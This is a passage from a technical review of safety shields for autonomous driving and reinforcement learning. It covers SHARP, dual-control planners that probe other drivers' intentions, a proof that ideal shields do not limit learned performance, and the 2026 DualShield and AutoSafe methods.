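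A driver who makes room only when the robot comes close is a harder case. In a 2023 follow-up, Hu and colleagues call SHARP's assumption about the human "overly conservative" and describe a trial with such a driver. In that trial, a planner that accounted for the shield but did not seek information held back and never finished overtaking.

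## Whether a shield must cost performance: work from 2022 to 2026

SHARP has no good plan for a driver who makes room only when another car comes close. In 2022, Hu and Fisac presented a planner that models such reactions and can have the car approach a driver partly to find out what the driver intends. That planner had no shield, but a 2023 follow-up added one and, like SHARP, anticipated when the shield would override the planner.

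### Acting in order to learn

The 2022 planner uses dual control, an idea that goes back to a 1960 paper by A. A. Feldbaum. A robot's action affects its progress toward its goal, but can also change how much the robot will learn. An action has a dual control effect if it has a nonzero probability of changing the robot's later uncertainty about something hidden. The measure of uncertainty is the variance or a higher central moment for a hidden number, such as how attentive a driver is, and the entropy for a hidden category, such as the lane a driver prefers. Entropy is highest when all the categories are equally likely.

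Suppose the robot thinks a driver is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to yield. If the robot stays well back, it learns nothing about which kind of driver it faces, because both kinds hold their lane. If it edges closer, a willing driver moves over with probability 0.8 and an unwilling one with probability 0.1, so either response makes the robot less uncertain. Its estimate that the driver is willing rises from 50 to 89 percent if the driver moves over and falls to 18 percent if the driver holds the lane.

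SHARP-SMPC cannot plan such a test, because its modeled driver behaves the same at every distance.

Some earlier planners encourage probing by adding a reward for information, λ · (H(bₖ) − H(bₖ₊₁)), where H is the entropy of the belief. The designer has to choose the weight λ, and if it is too large, the robot will probe drivers whose intentions don't affect its plan. Hu and Fisac's planner omits this reward. Information is valuable in it only because later actions in the scenario tree can depend on that information, so the robot probes only when probing lowers the expected total cost.

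This optimization problem is harder to solve because the human's possible actions and their probabilities now change whenever the optimizer changes the robot's actions. The problem is no longer a quadratic program, and the solver may settle on a plan that is only the best among similar plans. On a desktop computer, the solver took an average of 0.48 seconds with one human and 4.03 seconds with three, both longer than the 0.2-second time step. To keep the tree small, Hu and Fisac let it branch only for the first few steps. After that, the planner does not account for learning from new observations.

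Hu, Nakamura and Fisac tested the SHARP planner in simulation against four others, with 100 trials for each setting of each planner. SHARP achieved the best trade-off between performance and avoiding collisions. In one trial, the robot took 6 seconds to overtake a driver who was willing to make room. When it used a planner without dual control, it was still stuck behind the same driver after 10 seconds.

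The simulated drivers came from the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them, which probably made the results look better. Even so, Hu and Fisac could say only that the planner's collision rate stayed below 15 percent at its least cautious setting, which does not show that it would be safe in a real car.

### Probing without triggering the shield

A shield would prevent those collisions, but when a robot moves toward another car to test its driver, it also approaches the edge of the safe set, and the shield may interrupt the test. Hu and Fisac therefore worked with David Isele and Sangjae Bae of the Honda Research Institute to combine dual control with SHARP in a paper first posted in February 2023.

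The combined planner keeps SHARP's linear condition for predicting overrides, but the other driver's action in that condition depends on what the robot does. The planner can therefore choose a close approach if it predicts that the driver will yield in time, and avoid one that would probably end in an emergency maneuver.

Hu and colleagues first tested the combined planner on simulated drivers and pedestrians who react to the robot, without giving the planner the simulator's settings. They ran 50 trials in each of two situations and compared the combined planner with the 2022 planner, tuned until it had no collisions. The combined planner's average cost was 19 percent lower when overtaking (1.30 against 1.61) and 25 percent lower at an intersection with a pedestrian (1.25 against 1.67).

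These percentages combine the benefit of having a shield with the benefit of anticipating it, because the 2022 planner drove without one. It had to drive cautiously all the time to stay safe, while the combined planner could leave emergencies to its shield.

A third test separates the two better. Every planner had a shield, and the other car followed one of 50 trajectories from the Waymo dataset.

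| Planner, with a shield in every case | Cost |
|---|---|
| Dual control, anticipates overrides | 1.09 |
| Dual control, shielding-agnostic | 1.35 |
| Explicit reward for information | 1.57 |
| Scenario tree without dual control | 1.81 |
| Game-theoretic planner | 1.86 |
| Plans for the most likely intent only | 1.89 |

The first two planners differ mainly in whether they anticipate the shield, which is close to the comparison missing from the 2021 simulations. Anticipation lowered the cost by 19 percent. The statistical evidence is moderate. The p-value is 0.024, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time if anticipation had no effect. Hu and colleagues concede that this falls short of significance, although it would pass the common 5 percent threshold. They also call the costs averages in the text but medians in the caption of their box plot.

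Dual control helped here even though a recorded driver cannot respond to a test. The robot treats the recording as a live driver, so if it moves closer and the other car does not react, it learns not to count on that driver to make room.

The group also raced two one-tenth-scale cars on a Honda test track in San Jose. Each car was about 40 cm wide and each lane about 60 cm, so overtaking left little room. The car in front was programmed to yield with some probability when the other came close. Five planners were tested in five trials each, all with a Hamilton-Jacobi shield, and no cars collided. In a representative set of trials, the combined planner overtook about as well as an ideal planner that received the other car's plans in advance. The shielding-agnostic dual control planner turned hard to avoid the other car, triggered a shield override and wobbled.

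In the track tests, the planner that anticipated overrides without probing was the most conservative of the five, yet it sometimes came close to an unsafe state. Hu and colleagues explain that its estimates about the other car stayed too uncertain to predict overrides well. The tests included five trials per planner and no human drivers, so they are better evidence that the method runs on real hardware (each planning cycle took under 0.1 seconds) than of how much it improves driving.

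All of this work keeps the same safe set. *Deception Game*, a 2023 conference paper by Hu, Nakamura, Fisac and two others, changes the shield. Hu and colleagues describe it as a safety analysis in belief space, a Hamilton-Jacobi game whose state includes the robot's belief as well as the positions and speeds. Whether a situation counts as safe can then depend on what the robot will soon learn, which addresses over-caution. However, a guarantee that uses the belief also relies on the robot's model of how it learns, while SHARP's shield works even if the belief is wrong.

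### Learning behind a shield

Safety alone is easy, since a car that always stops will never run over a fallen cyclist. It is harder to combine strict safety with minimal loss of performance. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that under ideal conditions, a shield does not limit the final performance of a reinforcement learning agent, which improves by trial and error. Their result counters the common view that a shield limits how good the agent can become by getting in the way of learning.

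Oh and colleagues require the probability of ever entering the failure set to be zero. A popular but less strict approach in reinforcement learning limits the expected cost of failures. If a crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, a car that crashes once in a hundred trips is acceptable under that approach.

Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions in state s after which the next state is certain to lie in the largest possible safe set. Write φ(s, a) for the action the robot carries out when its policy proposes a. A perfect shield has two properties:

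- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The shield blocks every unsafe action and never changes a safe one. Oh and colleagues treat this shield as part of the environment. The agent proposes actions, then observes the rewards and next states that result from the actions the shield allows or substitutes.

An invented example shows why this does not reduce performance. A robot car is close behind a slower one, and accelerating would take it out of the safe set. The values below are the total future reward after each action.

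| Proposed action | Value without a shield | Action carried out | Value with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 | Brake | 1 |
| Hold speed | 6 | Hold speed | 6 |
| Brake | 1 | Brake | 1 |

An agent trained with the shield in place finds that proposing to accelerate is worth only 1, so it learns to hold its speed. This is also the best choice for an agent that knows the safety rule and considers only safe actions.

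The proof generalizes this. The highest value V(s) that an agent can reach behind the shield satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The best safe policy has a value that satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }.

The shield passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one, so its possible outputs are exactly the actions in A_safe(s). The two maximizations are therefore over the same actions. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

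A policy within ε of the best policy behind the shield is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy, provided the robot keeps the same shield when deployed. The agent also stays safe throughout training, by the same induction argument that establishes SHARP's safety. Hsu and colleagues had already argued that a robot behind an ideal shield can perform as well as any equally safe robot. The 2025 theorem also shows that ordinary learning algorithms can find such a policy.

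The theorem assumes that training starts inside the safe set, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the shield changes over time. The algorithm must also meet its usual conditions for convergence with the shield in place, such as trying enough different actions. The result concerns performance in the limit and does not bound training time.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it earned more reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. The car's observations had 72 dimensions in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the safety policy and its value function.

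They built two shields from these networks. The value-based shield used the learned value to judge whether an action was safe. The rollout-based shield simulated the safety policy for up to 100 steps after each proposed action, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle.

The rollout-based shield allowed no safety violations. The value-based one allowed some because of errors in the network, but fewer than either of two unshielded methods. In the goal task, agents behind both shields performed as well as an unshielded agent trained with the same algorithm. In the circle task, the agent behind the rollout-based shield learned faster than the others and reached a higher reward. The shield, Oh and colleagues suggest, kept it from wasting time on attempts that would have hit the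 wall.

The zero covers only the training of the task policy. Training the safety policy took another 2 million steps in simulation, at least 13 times as many as the task policy took. The rollout-based shield is also not perfect in the theorem's sense, because it tests a fallback maneuver, as backup-policy shields do, and may block safe actions. The experiments therefore suggest that an imperfect shield can be good enough, at least in tasks with stationary obstacles.

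### Whether the theorem contradicts SHARP

The theorem seems to contradict the motivation for SHARP. Oh and colleagues say an agent can train "entirely agnostic to the safety filter", but Hu and colleagues designed SHARP because planners that ignore the shield perform badly.

They use the word differently. The agent in the theorem has no description of the shield, but it experiences the result of every override, which a shielding-agnostic planner's model leaves out. In the example above, such a planner expects 10 from accelerating and gets 1. It makes the same mistake at the next step because its experience doesn't correct its model. SHARP would calculate the 1 in advance and the learning agent would discover it by trying to accelerate, after which both would hold their speed.

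So the theorem supports SHARP's premise that a robot should treat the shield as part of its world when choosing actions. It also offers learning as another way to do this. Learning takes a great many trials, and a new task needs a new policy, although the shield can stay the same. SHARP can plan for a new cost function without trials, but it needs a model of the vehicles and of human behavior, and there is no proof that its approximations give a plan close to the best.

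The theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state, but in SHARP's problem a driver's intent is hidden. For the theorem to apply, the agent would have to use its belief as part of the state or learn from a history of observations.

The theorem does not remove over-caution either. If a shield blocks actions that are safe in practice, the proof shows only that the agent can match the best policy the shield permits.

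### Guiding the plan and softening the override

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce the conflict between planner and shield without predicting each override as SHARP does.

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hamilton-Jacobi value V in both the shield and the planner. The shield uses it to make the smallest change to the robot's action that keeps the car safe. The planner is a diffusion model that gradually refines random control sequences, and it penalizes each predicted state in proportion to max(−V, 0). This penalty starts at the edge of the safe set, whereas the baseline planner's penalty in the SHARP simulations started only at the failure set.

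DualShield was tested in 100 simulated U-turns into traffic, with two other cars that might yield, ignore the robot or speed up to block it. It completed every turn without a collision, in 4.7 seconds on average. DualGuard-MPPI, an earlier planner that also has a Hamilton-Jacobi shield, had no collisions either, but completed only 80 percent of the turns and took 7.39 seconds. A diffusion planner with no shield was slightly faster than DualShield, at 4.3 seconds, but crashed in 10 percent of the trials.

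It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. DualGuard-MPPI already uses the safety value to reject unsafe candidates while planning, and Yang and colleagues attribute its slowness to how it searches for plans. A diffusion planner with the shield but without the penalty would have been a more direct comparison. DualShield also needed 0.78 seconds to compute each 0.1-second step, so it cannot yet run in real time. Its value function covers only the next second, which gives a weaker guarantee than a safe set in which the robot can stay forever.

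Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, object to the abrupt switch between the robot's own action and the safe one. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two:

action carried out = (1 − λ) · learned action + λ · safe action.

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. Mixing multiplies the variance of the robot's random exploration by (1 − λ)², so the robot also explores less as it approaches danger. At λ = 0.5, a quarter of the variance remains.

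Cao and colleagues' argument is directly relevant to the 2025 theorem. When a shield is part of the environment, different unsafe proposals can lead to the same action, so the agent cannot tell which was closer to being acceptable. In the table above, proposing to accelerate and proposing to brake both result in braking. They argue that this slows learning. With a mixture, a small change in the proposal still changes the outcome as long as λ is below 1, so the agent can tell which direction is better.

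Mixing two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. If the robot plans to pass an obstacle on the right and the safety policy would pass it on the left, the average steers the robot into the obstacle. Cao and colleagues choose λ to keep the estimated probability of an unsafe action below a tolerance, and allow a hard override as an additional check. In simulated control tasks, they report that AutoSafe was as safe as standard shields and performed as well as or better than other safe learning methods. They also used it to train a physical cart to balance a pole.

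Their prediction that hard overrides slow learning does not match the result on the circle task, where Oh and colleagues' agent learned fastest with a shield that switched abruptly. Hard overrides may both speed up and slow down learning, because a shield prevents many useless attempts but also keeps the agent from learning how the blocked actions differ. The balance probably depends on the task. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning with a shield to future work.
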